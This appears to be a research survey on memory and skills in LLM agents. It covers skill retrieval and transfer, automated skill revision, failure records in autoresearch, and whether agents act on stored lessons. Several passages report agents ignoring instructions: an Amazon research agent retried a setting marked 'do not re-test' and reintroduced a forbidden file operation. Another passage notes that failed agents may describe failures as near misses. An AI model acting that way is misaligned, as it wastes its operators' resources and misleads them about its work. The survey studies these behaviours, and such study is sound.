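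Much of the documents' large apparent benefit for naming risks came from the answer format, because the scorer accepted only four labels and the document listed them. After Bek and colleagues corrected this and other scoring problems, the gain from the full package on this task fell from 37.6 to 7.9 points, measured on the six models without severe technical failures. Documents still helped with interpretive work, such as assessing the quality of a company's earnings, where the full package gave the best results.

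In another condition, agents wrote their own skill documents within the same 12 turns. Their average score rose by only 0.5 points, while the median number of tokens doubled. In a smaller follow-up with no length limit on the documents, the gain was 3.9 points, and agents given comparable human-written documents scored 6.6 points higher still. Writing a procedure before the task can help a little, but the largest gains in this study came from tested programs, which these agents did not have.

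### Finding the right skill in a large collection

In many of these tests, the agent has only a few skills to choose from. To study larger collections, Jiang and colleagues mixed the right skills for each SkillsBench task with unrelated or similar ones, in pools of 5 to 100. They measured precision, the share of the skills an agent opened while working that belonged to the task. Averaged over two agents, precision fell from 29.6% in pools of five to 3.3% in pools of 100.

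Even in the largest pools, the agents opened between 54% and 74% of the right skills, but their precision was low because they also opened many others. Choosing a skill from its description was also much easier than the agents' results would imply. A simple comparison of embeddings ranked a right skill first for 88.3% of tasks in pools of five and 76.9% in pools of 100. When the other skills were similar to the right one, the figures were 70.5% and 53.4%.

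The success rate did not fall as precision fell. It was 36.4% in the smallest pools and 39.3% in the largest. Related skills may have helped as much as the intended ones, or the skills may have contributed little at any pool size. Gemini, the model used in this experiment, had solved 36.0% of SkillsBench tasks without any skills when Li and colleagues tested it with the same harness.

*How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reports a clearer loss. Pass rates on SkillsBench fell at each step as the agent had to pick the right skills from among others, then search a large collection for them, and then work with a collection that did not contain them. The best search method let the agent write several queries and inspect the results. Rewriting the retrieved skills for the task recovered much of the loss if they were already reasonably relevant. On Terminal-Bench 2, search and rewriting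 together raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 57.7% to 65.5%. Better search software may also help, since even the strongest standard retrieval model had limited success at matching requests to skills on *SkillRet* (2026), a benchmark with 4,392 test queries.

### Skills learned in one role and used in another

An agent can easily find a skill that doesn't suit the kind of work it is doing. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues, 2026) introduces AFTER, a benchmark that tests how well skills transfer. It has 382 office and software tasks from six professional roles, including project manager and data scientist. It also has 22 skills, some of which several roles share.

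The clearest result concerns a skill for handling PDF files. Revising it using project managers' tasks improved results on other tasks for that role by 11.7 points, and the same method produced a 6.2-point improvement for data scientists. When Belikova and colleagues swapped the two revised skills, results fell by 4.8 to 7.5 points. The managers' tasks involved using PDFs to prepare summaries for executives, while the data scientists' tasks involved extracting data for analysis. With only one skill and two roles, this shows that such losses occur but not how common they are.

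Success on the source tasks was also a poor predictor of success on new ones. Belikova and colleagues compared five systems that revise skills from run records. After narrow experience, one system gained 14.9 points on its training tasks but lost 2.7 on the test tasks. Another lost 1.4 points on the test tasks after narrow experience but gained 18.0 after more varied experience, though variety did not help every system.

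Accuracy on test tasks was 73.1% with skills revised using records from several models, compared with 36.0% to 59.4% with skills based on a single model's records. Records from weaker models were more useful than those from stronger ones, possibly because they contained more mistakes to learn from.

AFTER also reports more favourable results for skills written by models. Each of its 22 skills has two versions, one adapted from public human-written sources and one drafted by a model as a general reference. When models answered in a single call without tools, they often did better with the model-drafted version. However, even counting the better version for each model, skills raised the share of fully solved tasks by only 2.8 points on average. One round of revision by an agent that had examined run records improved the human-written versions by a further 3.7 to 6.7 points.

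### Skill∞: repeated testing and revision

Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill∞*, used much more feedback to improve skills automatically. Each skill starts as a generic text that identifies the task but contains no specific advice. An optimising agent then repeats the following steps:

1. It has another agent try training tasks with the current skill.
2. It reads the run records, the tests that scored them and, where useful, the reference solutions.
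3. It writes one or two revised skills. For each, it states what should improve and what result would prove it wrong.
4. It obtains each revision's score on a set of validation tasks.
5. A separate reviewing agent, which has not seen the first agent's reasoning, rejects revisions that change nothing of substance, are unusable or never get loaded.
6. The optimising agent chooses the version to continue with, or stops. It can write at most four revisions per skill.

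The instructions for this procedure are themselves a skill, and the agent first used the procedure to improve them. The improved instructions require stronger evidence. If a revision ties with the previous version, the agent may choose it only when a run shows progress on the failure the revision was meant to fix.

Tao and colleagues tested the finished skills on 83 SkillsBench tasks, with Codex and GPT-6 Luna. They compared the skills with SkillCreator, which runs Anthropic's skill-writing tool automatically, and with *SkillEvolver* (2026), in which one agent revises a skill after watching other agents use it.

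| Skill | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5% |
| Written by the agent before the task | 42.9% |
| SkillCreator | 48.0% |
| SkillEvolver | 54.5% |
| Skill∞ with its original instructions | 55.9% |
| Human-written | 56.4% |
| Skill∞ with its improved instructions | 60.7% |

Skill∞ also outscored human-written skills by 5.3 points with a different model and by 3.6 points with a different harness. In the main test, it scored 92% on the five mathematics tasks, compared with 40% for human-written skills, but human-written skills scored at least 10 points higher in cybersecurity, natural science and finance.

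A skill for exporting the parts of a 3D scene as separate files shows how the feedback entered the text. With the generic skill, the agent failed all five test attempts. In a training run, all 60 individual parts were correct, but a file that combined several of them was wrong. The optimising agent compared the run with the reference solution and found that the agent doing the task had grouped the parts incorrectly and ignored their position in the whole scene. It added rules for both to the instructions, along with a script that applied them. With the new skill, the agent passed all five attempts.

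The comparison with human authors is uneven. SkillsBench's contributors wrote their skills independently of the benchmark and could not tailor them to individual tasks. Skill∞ had the tests and solutions of related training tasks, and scores for every revision. It also used about 8.7 million input tokens per skill, most of them repeated text that costs less to process. Tao and colleagues point out that the method works only where a program can score the results reliably. Using it for the laboratory agent would require practice orders, a program to check each one and, ideally, examples of correct purchases.

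## Lessons and failed experiments in automated research

Skill∞ needed an automatic score for every revision of a skill. Machine-learning research provides one at almost every step, because a program can train a model and test it on held-out data. Agents that run such experiments on their own often repeat ones that have already failed, and written records of failures can reduce this repetition. In a comparison of five agents, those that kept their memory of earlier research tasks found good solutions sooner than those that started afresh, but most finished with solutions of about the same quality.

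### The research loop

Many of these agents follow a pattern that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published in 2026 as a 630-line script called autoresearch:

1. The agent reads a file of instructions and earlier findings, along with the best training script so far.
2. It edits the script, for example by changing the size of the model or the way it learns.
3. The harness runs the script, and an evaluator that the agent cannot alter returns a score.
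4. If the score has improved, the harness keeps the edit. Otherwise it discards the edit, and the loop starts again.

The agent has to choose its next edit, much as a question-answering agent has to choose its next query. The script doesn't show discarded edits, so their failure is recorded only in the experiment log or the agent's context window. The agent may repeat a failed experiment because it no longer sees the record, or because the failure happened in another branch of the search. It may also see the record and try again anyway. In Karpathy's setting, a repeat took only five minutes on a single graphics processor.

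### Retrying a forbidden setting at Amazon

Repeating experiments takes more computing time in industry. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve weeks and more than 220 experiments on two parts of Amazon's book recommendation system. One part finds books similar to those a customer has bought, and each experiment on it took 9 to 19 hours on several processors. The other sorts books into a hierarchy of clusters, and each experiment on it took 6 to 52 minutes.

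On the clustering system, training for 100 epochs (passes through the data) made the model overfit, meaning it matched its training data too closely. This finding was in the agent's instruction file with the note "do not re-test", but the agent still tried 100 epochs at least six times over several runs.

Chandran and colleagues attribute such repeats to limited context windows, the lack of a lasting record of failures, and the agent's habit of arguing that the situation is different this time. The first two causes cannot fully explain the 100-epoch case, because the warning was in the instructions. The case is one example of agents failing to act on lessons they are given. But the agent's argument is not always wrong. The right number of epochs depends on the model and the data, both of which changed during the project, and the warning did not include the conditions under which it applied.

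On the other system, the agent ran about five experiments with settings already recorded as failures, which wasted roughly 45 to 95 hours of computing. In one run, it also reintroduced a forbidden file operation six times in four iterations. During one campaign, a second model that reviewed the agent's code returned 14 malformed messages in a row, so some corrections may never have reached the agent.

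The team moved the findings into storage that outlasts each job. They report that this made repeats rarer, though some still occurred, such as the 100-epoch retries. The best version of the similarity system outperformed the engineers' work. Its six suggestions included the customer's next purchase 6.9% of the time, up from 3.8%. That improvement also involved new agents for repairing code and redirecting the search, so it does not measure the value of the memory alone.

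### One error in 72 near-identical programs

Some research agents explore a tree of programs instead of improving a single script. At each step, the agent drafts a new program, debugs a broken one or improves a working one. Au, Acherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents*, studied two such agents, AIDE and ML-Master, on nine prediction tasks, using two-hour runs with GPT-5-mini. When a program crashed, the agent received the error message only when debugging that program, not when working on other branches, and 46% of AIDE's attempts hit a bug that had already occurred in the same search.

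In one run, the agent AIDE had to predict rainfall. Its first program used a setting that the installed version of LightGBM, a library for decision-tree models, no longer accepted. AIDE wrote nearly the same program 72 more times, and only 2 of the run's 74 programs worked.

Au and colleagues added a shared registry of bugs. After a crash, the harness stores the type of error and the approach that caused it, and adds a fix when some branch finds one. Every later prompt includes a list of banned patterns and working replacements. On the rainfall task, 31 of 39 programs now worked. The agent used the extra working attempts to combine three models, which raised its score from 0.875 to 0.952 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Over ten runs of each task, AIDE's results changed as follows:

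| | Without registry | With registry |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that repeat a known bug | 46% | 7.8% |
| Programs that run without error | 54.7% | 79.0% |
| Runs that produce a valid solution | 73 of 90 | 90 of 90 |
| Runs that place in the top 10% of human entrants | 22 | 38 |

With the registry, ML-Master's top placements rose from 18 to 29. Much of each agent's improvement came from a single task, on which the agent won no medals without the registry and a medal in every run with it. AIDE's average score changed by at most 0.004 on five of the nine tasks. The registry mainly helped runs that an error had blocked. It also came with a rule that abandons a branch after a timeout, so shared memory may not account for the whole effect.

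The registry works well partly because its entries are facts about the environment, such as a library rejecting an outdated setting. These facts hold in every branch, whereas the best number of epochs may differ between branches. The entries also include the cause of a failure. In a separate experiment, Au and colleagues encouraged ML-Master to tune its models. Its own memory recorded the resulting crashes as failures without the reason, and the agent kept trying variants of the same broken code.

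### Records of negative knowledge

*Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch* (Wang, 2026) proposes a fixed format for failure patterns. Each record describes the approach, what happened, why it failed and what to try instead. Five more fields classify the failure using fixed lists of values. The last column of the table shows an invented classification of the 100-epoch failure.

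| Field | Allowed values | 100-epoch failure |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | Implementation, communication or method; in the physics study also hypothesis or measurement | Method |
| Scope | Local, limited to certain conditions, or general | Limited to certain conditions |
| Degree | Contradicted, partial, inconclusive, unstable, caused by an artifact, or overclaimed | Contradicted |
| Action | Retry, change the method, narrow the claim, or abandon the route | Narrow the claim |
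| Risk | Low (omission), medium (drift) or high (false progress) | Medium |

After an attempt ends, a separate agent, the curator, writes the record from the attempt's code, logs and notes. Wang separates attempting from recording because an agent that has just failed may describe its failure as a near miss. The records are short enough that the whole bank fits in a prompt.

Before the next experiment, the research agent must mark each record as adopted or rejected and give a reason that refers to the specific failure. In the physics study described below, agents instead listed the records they used and those they rejected, with one sentence of explanation. An agent could still reject the 100-epoch record because the model had changed, but it would have to write down that reason, and a person could check it.

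### Results with failure records

Wang first tested the records on 38 scientific programming tasks from ScienceAgentBench, using Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| Condition | Tasks solved | Tokens of memory | Median total tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 12 | – | – |
| Retry without memory | 12 | – | – |
| Retry with one failure record | 14 | 296 | 53,000 |
| Three attempts, with earlier code and errors in the prompt | 17 | 1,109 | 56,000 |
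| Further attempt, with one record of three failures | 18 | 795 | 101,000 |

The single record led to only two more solved tasks, which could be chance. The record of three failures led to one more solved task than the raw code and errors did, but the record condition also included an extra attempt. The record was shorter than the raw code and errors, but writing it and making the extra attempt brought total token use to nearly twice that of the raw condition. Token use per agent would fall if several later agents used the same record.

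A record of earlier attempts can lead the next agent to a different approach. In one task, an agent had to predict one person's brain signals from another's. It tried three versions of the same type of neural network, adjusting the size and training schedule with the raw errors in view, but each ran out of time. The curator concluded that all three had failed because training was too slow on a CPU, and recommended linear regression. The next agent followed the advice and passed.

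The second study involved equations for a wave travelling on a current, which have no standard simulation method. Agents first tested various numerical methods and built a bank of 58 records, 43 of them negative. On three later simulation tasks, agents solved none without the bank, one with only the positive records, and all three with only the negative ones.

In one of these tasks, the simulation became unstable at a steep front in the current. One record included a warning that a damping setting suitable for smooth waves was far too weak for such fronts, along with a value that had worked. The agent used this value and succeeded in its second round. According to the agent's notes, the value came from a test with exactly the same starting front, so the task was not entirely new. The negative records also contained working solutions and outnumbered the positive ones by almost three to one,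 so this result does not show that agents learn more from failures than from successes. The test on a different system of equations is better evidence of transfer. Agents without a bank solved none of its four tasks, and agents with records from the first system solved two.

A failure record can also keep an agent from retrying an approach that would work later. *Épi* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent designed to record why it abandoned each dead end and to keep the abandoned code on its own branch. If a later finding means the reason no longer applies, the agent can resume work from that branch.

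### Organon's lists of edits already tried

How widely a system shares its failures also affects how often it repeats them. *Organon* (Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that improves programs through a series of workers. Each worker starts without memory and creates its program by editing an existing one, the parent. The main agent runs throughout the task and can rewrite its search method, including what it tells the workers.

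On a programming-contest problem called AHC008, the main agent kept finding duplicate work and widened the workers' memory each time:

| Duplicate work | What the agent changed |
|---|---|
| Two lines of programs contained the same edit | It showed each worker the edits already tried on its parent |
| Five of ten attempts repeated one idea within a single line | It extended the list to all of the parent's ancestors |
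| Four workers with different parents pursued the same idea | It added a check for repetition across the whole run |

The best score rose from 3.67 million to 8.88 million over 100 attempts. The agent also changed how it chose parents and how large an edit it allowed. Ahmed and colleagues leave separating these effects to future work.

The lists cannot prevent duplicates among workers that run at the same time. On another contest problem, four of eight simultaneous workers made the same change, and all four lowered the score. The agent then limited itself to three workers at once and wrote each worker's instructions only when that worker started. On the same problem, its digest of past attempts was useless for a while because it copied the first line of each report, which was always the same sentence.

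Organon also reports a case where a stored fact worked better than a stored program. The task was to pack 26 circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii. The best program's output depended on elapsed time, so it varied slightly between runs. After 17 attempts without progress, the agent stored the positions and radii of the best arrangement and gave them to every worker as a starting point. The sum then rose from 2.6287 to 2.6353.

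### DiscoveryAgent's findings and code

*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) keeps declarative and procedural memory separate. The system investigates one hypothesis per round. After each round, a group of agents adds the relevant findings to a written report and removes redundant ones. This report, called "empirical memory", is the declarative part. The system uses it to propose the next hypothesis, which a scientist can edit or replace. The "procedural memory" tracks the growing codebase so that the coding agent can reuse it.

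DiscoveryAgent, working without a scientist, classified variable stars with 86.2% accuracy, averaged across star types. A coding agent that worked in a loop toward the same goal reached 84.1%. The comparison is between two whole systems, so it does not show how much the memories contributed.

The system also saves a checkpoint of every step. In one project, an auditing agent discovered that model development had used the test data. Queen and colleagues found the round in which this happened, restored an earlier checkpoint and repeated the affected work. Restoring a clean state also removes any conclusions that later rounds drew from the faulty result, whereas deleting a single bad lesson leaves them in place.

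### Persistent and reset agents

The clearest measurement of what experience adds to automated research comes from Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*. They gave agents a series of related tasks under two conditions. A persistent agent continued in the same session and workspace, so it kept its conversation, code and results. A reset agent started every task with a new session and an empty workspace. The series came from nine families of three to five tasks each:

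| Setting | Task families | What the tasks share |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial data | Hidden factors; a small pool of relevant variables; a variable that switches the rule | The input data, with a different rule to predict each time |
| Finding an equation | One family | Equations that become simpler after a change of variables |
| Forecasting | Energy systems; traffic networks; electricity transformers | Daily cycles and similar measurements |
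| Real-world tables | Two sets from existing benchmarks | Only general working methods |

An agent cannot solve a new task by resubmitting an old solution. In the equation family, for example, the fourth task breaks a symmetry that is useful in the others, so the agent has to check whether its earlier method still applies.

Agents had 30 minutes per task and could submit any number of solutions, but had to choose one as final. The harness afterward scored every submission from 0 to 1 on hidden test data. The comparison excluded the first task in each series because agents had no earlier experience to use, which left 32 tasks per agent.

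### Search utility

A final score does not reveal how quickly an agent found a good solution. Qin and colleagues therefore also measure search utility, the average over the time budget of the best score reached so far:

$$U = \frac{1}{B}\int_0^B \max_{j:\,t_j \le t} r_j \, dt$$

*B* is the time budget, and *r<sub>j</sub>* is the score of the solution the agent completed at time *t<sub>j</sub>*. The best score counts as zero until the first valid solution.

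In an invented example, a persistent agent reaches a score of 0.70 after 6 minutes and 0.80 after 18. A reset agent reaches the same scores after 12 and 24 minutes. Their search utilities over 30 minutes are:

$$U_{\text{persistent}} = \frac{12 \times 0.70 + 12 \times 0.80}{30} = 0.60, \qquad U_{\text{reset}} = \frac{12 \times 0.70 + 6 \times 0.80}{30} = 0.44$$

The persistent agent gains 16 points on a 100-point scale, although both agents begin and end with equally good solutions. Every minute without a solution counts as zero, so finding a first solution early raises the score heavily.

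### Earlier solutions and similar final results

Qin and colleagues tested five models, each with a standard coding harness. The table shows how many points the persistent agent gained over the reset agent, and how long each took to produce a valid solution.

| Model | Search utility | First solution | Final solution | Minutes to first valid solution, persistent and reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +21.3 | +1.8 | +0.4 | 9.5 and 18.7 |
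| Sonnet 4.6 | +20.9 | +7.0 | +7.6 | 7.7 and 16.3 |
| Opus 5 | +7.5 | +1.3 | −0.9 | 7.7 and 11.1 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | +6.1 | −1.0 | −0.8 | 6.1 and 8.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | +3.0 | +0.2 | 8.4 and 9.2 |

Search utility rose for all five models, but the smaller gains are uncertain because most comparisons used a single pair of runs. When Qin and colleagues repeated the comparison three times with GPT-5.6-Sol, the gain in search utility varied by up to 7.1 points, more than that model's average gain.

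The persistent agents' lead shrank over time. Averaged over the five models, their best solution was 24.0 points ahead after a quarter of the budget, 15.7 at the halfway point, 6.5 after three quarters and 1.2 at the deadline. By then, the persistent agents were still ahead with only two of the models, Kimi K3 and Sonnet 4.6.

Most of the benefit of memory came at the start of the task. Kimi K3 produced its first valid solution 9.2 minutes earlier with memory. If that solution scored about 0.70, the head start would account for 21 points, almost exactly the measured gain. When Qin and colleagues measured from each agent's first valid solution, only Sonnet still did clearly better with memory, by 6.6 points. After they also subtracted the score of that first solution, no model had an advantage. Memory therefore helped agents find a first valid solution sooner, and sometimes a better one, but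 it did not make them better at improving it.

The faster start came partly from fewer broken submissions. Without memory, 30.7% of Sonnet's attempts and 11.4% of Kimi's failed, compared with 7.7% and 1.8% with memory. For GPT-5.6-Sol, however, the share rose from 1.7% to 8.3%.

Sonnet's improvement in final results came mainly from two task families. It gained 41.2 points on finding equations and 18.5 on energy forecasting, but only 1.2 on average over the other seven. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol had the best final results without memory and gained nothing from it, perhaps because they had less room to improve. Memory also seems to help less when agents have more time. In a test of GPT-5.6-Sol on one family, its gains from memory in search utility and final score shrank as the time budget increased from 15 to 60 minutes.

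### Matched, shuffled and no insights

A persistent session carries over lessons, working code and the whole conversation, so the main experiment cannot show which of them helped. In a smaller experiment, Qin and colleagues started every task with a fresh session and passed on only written "insight cards". An agent writes these cards about its earlier experiments. They include a claim, the evidence for it, a recommended action and the conditions under which it may fail. There were three conditions:

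- *Matched.* The agent received all the cards from earlier tasks in the same series.
- *Shuffled.* It received cards from an unrelated series.
- *None.* It received no cards.

Comparing matched cards with no cards measures the effect of having any notes, while comparing matched with shuffled cards isolates the effect of relevant content. The table shows the difference in points on four energy-forecasting tasks.

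| Model | Final solution, matched minus none | Final solution, matched minus shuffled | First solution, matched minus shuffled | Search utility, matched minus shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | +14.7 | −0.2 | −2.9 | +25.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | +5.0 | +0.2 | +5.9 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | +0.3 | −3.2 | +3.9 | −27.3 |
| Opus 5 | +0.2 | +1.0 | +2.6 | −15.5 |

Sonnet's final score improved by 14.7 points with cards from its own earlier lessons and by 14.9 points with shuffled cards, which came from an unrelated series. GPT-5.4 also gained about as much from the shuffled cards as from its own, so the gains don't seem to depend on lessons from the same series. Some of the shuffled cards dealt with other kinds of forecasting and may have contained useful general advice. Reading any careful notes may also change how an agent works.

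Relevant cards gave three of the four models a better first solution, but the same three then had lower search utility. With only four tasks, chance could have produced many of these differences, so the experiment cannot rule out a benefit from relevant lessons. It does show that researchers who compare against an empty memory can credit a lesson's content with an improvement that unrelated text would also have produced.

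### Lessons that helped and lessons that misled

The most useful lessons in the run records left something for the agent to check. In a solar-power task, matched cards suggested modelling a regular cycle first and then the remaining variation. The agent tested the inherited cycle length, found that it did not fit, and replaced it. Its first solution had an error of 0.54, compared with 1.41 for the agent with shuffled cards. Their final errors were closer, at 0.41 and 0.48.

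In another energy task, the cards described the data so closely that Sonnet took them as a guide to the best method. It had a valid solution after 9.2 minutes and did not improve on it. With shuffled cards, it needed 21.4 minutes but tried a wider range of models and reduced the final error from 0.588 to 0.543. The agent without cards did slightly better, with an error of 0.538.

Opus 5 drew too broad a lesson from a mistake. On its first task in one series, it started a large experiment before saving any solution and ran out of time. It then wrote itself a rule to save a valid solution within about three minutes, before any tuning. On a later task, it followed the rule by training a simple model on part of the data, and submitted only two valid solutions. The reset agent submitted eight, combined 11 neural networks and scored 0.998, compared with 0.978 for the persistent agent. Other work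 on the same computer also slowed this series down, so the rule may not explain the whole difference. The rule prevented another missing submission, but it did not cover how to use the remaining 27 minutes.

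## Whether agents act on the lessons they are given

Amazon's research agent retried a setting that its instructions told it not to test again, whereas Opus 5 stuck too closely to its own rule about saving early. Researchers can test whether a memory's content matters by damaging the stored text and checking what changes. In such tests, agents depend heavily on full records of old runs, but replacing their lessons with gibberish often has little effect on how frequently they succeed. However, experiments that follow individual actions show that agents do act on short lessons, including wrong ones.

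### Damaging the stored experience

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, call an agent faithful to its experience if its behaviour causally depends on that experience. They altered run records and lessons separately:

| Change | Run records | Lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Remove | Leave out the whole section | Leave out the whole section |
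| Empty | Keep the heading, delete the examples | Keep the heading, delete the lessons |
| Shuffle | Put the steps of each run in random order | – |
| Irrelevant | Use records of unrelated tasks | Use statements such as "Art expresses human creativity and emotion" |
| Corrupt | – | Replace some of the words with error codes |
| Filler | – | Replace all the text with symbols such as "$$$ ###" |

The researchers applied these changes to four memory systems. ExpeL and Dynamic Cheatsheet both provide rules and records of old runs, and Dynamic Cheatsheet updates a compact memory after each task. ReasoningBank provides only lessons. G-Memory serves a team of agents and stores lessons, run records collected in advance and records of the team's own work.

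The 13 models included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and seven sizes of the open model Qwen3. The nine environments covered four kinds of task:

- *Knowledge questions:* HotpotQA, FEVER, GPQA-Diamond and the engineering part of MMLU-Pro
- *Mathematics:* AIME 2024 and Game of 24
- *Household tasks:* ALFWorld
- *Websites:* WebArena and WebShop

Each system ran only on some of these.

### Run records and lessons compared

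Damaging the records of past runs often lowered success sharply. With G-Memory and the largest Qwen3 model, the agents solved 78.4% of ALFWorld's 134 games. Success fell to 47.8% when Zhao and colleagues replaced the records collected in advance with irrelevant ones, but only to 77.6%, one game fewer, when they replaced the lessons with filler. With GPT-5.2, shuffling the steps in the agents' own records lowered success from 75.4% to 47.0%, while damaging the lessons had little or no consistent effect.

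ExpeL showed the same asymmetry. On HotpotQA, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 53% of questions correctly with intact memory and between 47% and 56% with altered lessons. Larger Qwen3 models performed better overall but were no more sensitive to the content of their lessons. In ExpeL each model writes its own lessons, and larger models should write better ones, so poorly written lessons are unlikely to fully explain this lack of sensitivity.

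ReasoningBank gives agents only lessons, without run records, so it is a good test of whether lessons matter little only because agents prefer the records. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, removing the lessons lowered success on all four WebArena sites tested. But corrupting the lessons or replacing them with irrelevant or meaningless ones had little effect, and some of these changes slightly improved the results. Two Qwen3 models and Gemini 3 Pro were similarly insensitive to the lessons' content.

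Adding a block of text may therefore help regardless of what it says. ReasoningBank's instruction to discuss the memory items at each step could make the model reason more carefully. In Qin and colleagues' experiment, shuffled insight cards helped Sonnet as much as relevant ones, which fits this explanation. Chance may also contribute, since each WebArena site has fewer than 200 tasks, too few for a difference of a few points on one site to mean much.

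### Three proposed causes

Zhao and colleagues attribute the weak effect of lessons to their content, to the way models process them and to the tasks.

Lessons can be too vague or fit the current task badly. Agents failed some WebArena tasks with lessons that they had solved without them. In these cases, some agents pursued a goal the lesson suggested instead of the user's, some relied on wrong assumptions about the page, and others drew conclusions too early. On the shopping site, pursuing the lesson's goal accounted for 45% of these failures with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 79% with Qwen3-32B.

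One user asked how much refund to expect for a cancelled order, including shipping. The agent recalled a lesson that advised against opening an order's details if the total was visible. It reported a total from the list and failed. Without lessons, it opened the details and gave the right amount.

The team used integrated gradients, which estimates how strongly each part of a prompt influences the model's output. In ExpeL with Qwen3 models, lessons had little influence, records of earlier runs had a moderate and stable influence, and the current run dominated in the later layers of the network. But the team calculated these scores only for the agent's last action. A lesson about where to begin could have shaped the whole run and still have had little influence on that last action.

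On some tasks, a model may already know enough to answer without the experience stored in its memory. On 100 questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA, Qwen3-32B scored 62% with intact memory and between 63% and 65% however the memory was altered, even when the run records were damaged. On MuSiQue, another set of questions that require several facts, it scored 48% with intact memory and between 43% and 47% with altered memory.

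The failures in the first group suggest that agents do not always ignore lessons. In the refund example, the agent cited the lesson and acted on it.

### Unchanged success with changed steps

Zhao and colleagues define faithfulness by an agent's behaviour but mainly measure its success rate. That rate can stay the same even when the agent takes different steps, or when Gain and Regression cancel out.

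In *The Compliance Trap*, Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026) checked the agent's steps directly. They wrote short, plausible-sounding lessons for WebArena tasks. The lessons named real page elements but led to the wrong result. The agent saw the lesson at every step, and a model judged whether the agent's first action followed it.

| Model | First action followed the wrong lesson | Success on those tasks without memory | Success with the wrong lesson |
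|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 63% | 23.4% | 21.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 63% | 38.1% | 30.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69% | 26.4% | 17.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72% | 46.3% | 27.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 66% | 49.0% | 23.5% |

The smallest Gemma model began by following the wrong lesson on 47 of 75 tasks, but lost only one success on those tasks. Judged by success alone, it would seem to have ignored the lesson. The stronger models followed wrong lessons about as often, but lost more successes because they had more to lose. With Qwen3.5-27B, a wrong lesson did more harm when it appeared at every step than at the first step only.

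These rates may be higher than usual, because Chen and colleagues chose tasks where memory had already changed a Qwen model's result. Some agents may also have taken the same first step without the lesson, although the judge saw what the agent did without memory for comparison.

The two studies are compatible. An agent would produce both results if it followed plausible lessons, even wrong ones, and ignored lines of symbols, which give it nothing to act on. It is still more puzzling that filler preserved most of the benefit of real lessons in ReasoningBank.

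The content of an agent's notes clearly matters when they concern its current task. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) describes an agent trained to use saved notes after the harness replaces its context. Erasing the notes lowered success by 14.1 points on average over four environments, and swapping in notes from another task lowered it by 11.5. The agent's own notes contain details of the current task that the model cannot guess. Training may also have made this agent rely on its notes more than an untrained one would.

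Timing also affects whether agents use memory. *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) reports a small evaluation in which coding agents almost never opened a memory store on their own, even when it contained useful facts. When the harness inserted the same facts at the relevant moment, the agents received them every time. ExpWeaver, the method in *Rethinking Experience Utilization in Self-Evolving Language Model Agents* (2026), lets the agent decide as it reasons when it needs to draw on experience.

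### Copying old runs, errors included

Relying on records of past runs helps only if the records are good. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three agents that are given similar past tasks and their outputs. One writes code to query health records, one plans a car's path and one identifies attacks on a network. The more a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more the new output resembled the old one. They call this experience-following.

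This correlation does not prove copying, because similar tasks often have similar correct answers. In a second, more convincing experiment, Xiong and colleagues gave the driving agent the same retrieved examples but replaced the stored outputs with correct ones. The agent performed better from the start, and its lead over the original system grew over time when that system stored its runs with little or no selection. The original agent was copying errors, storing the results and retrieving them for later tasks.

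The rule for storing runs therefore had a large effect. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o-mini, with these results:

| What the system stores | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the initial examples | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every run | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Runs that a model judges good | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Runs that match the correct answer closely enough | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

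Storing every run was worse than storing none. The team also tried deleting records after several uses if the tasks that used them had gone badly on average. When results were judged against the correct answers, deletion raised accuracy on network attacks from 63.3% to 67.7%. When a model judged the results instead, deletion lowered accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%, apparently because it removed useful records.

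### One old run presented in different ways

An agent can also copy a detail that was correct in the old run but is wrong for the new task. For example, the laboratory agent may read the record of last month's glove order and reuse its project code when buying pipettes. *Beyond Retrieval* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how far changing the way a record is presented can prevent this.

They collected 623 successful runs from WebArena, AppWorld and WorkArena, a set of office tasks on a business website. They then created 2,391 new tasks, most of which kept an old procedure but changed details such as names, files or dates. For each new task, the harness selected one old run and used it in every memory condition. The agent, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, received either the full record, a general summary written in advance, or a note that a model wrote after seeing the new task. Li and colleagues call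 the last method query-conditioned reuse. For the pipette order, such a note might read:

| Part of the note | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Procedure that still applies | Search, compare three offers, check stock, pay |
| Details to look up again | Part number, supplier, project code |
| Conditions for reuse | The supplier is on the approved list |
| Final check | The order history shows one order with the right code |

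The table gives averages over the three environments.

| Memory | Success | Tool calls | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4% | 24.6 | 15,200 |
| General summary | 47.9% | 20.8 | 8,100 |
| Full record | 51.6% | 21.9 | 18,400 |
| Note written for the new task | 62.3% | 16.7 | 9,400 |

The note's advantage over the full record was largest when many details had changed. With no changes, the full record raised success by 26.9 points and the note by 29.6. With the largest changes, the full record raised it by 2.2 points and the note by 20.1. In those cases, agents with the full record reused an outdated detail on 46.9% of tasks, compared with 10.9% for agents with the note.

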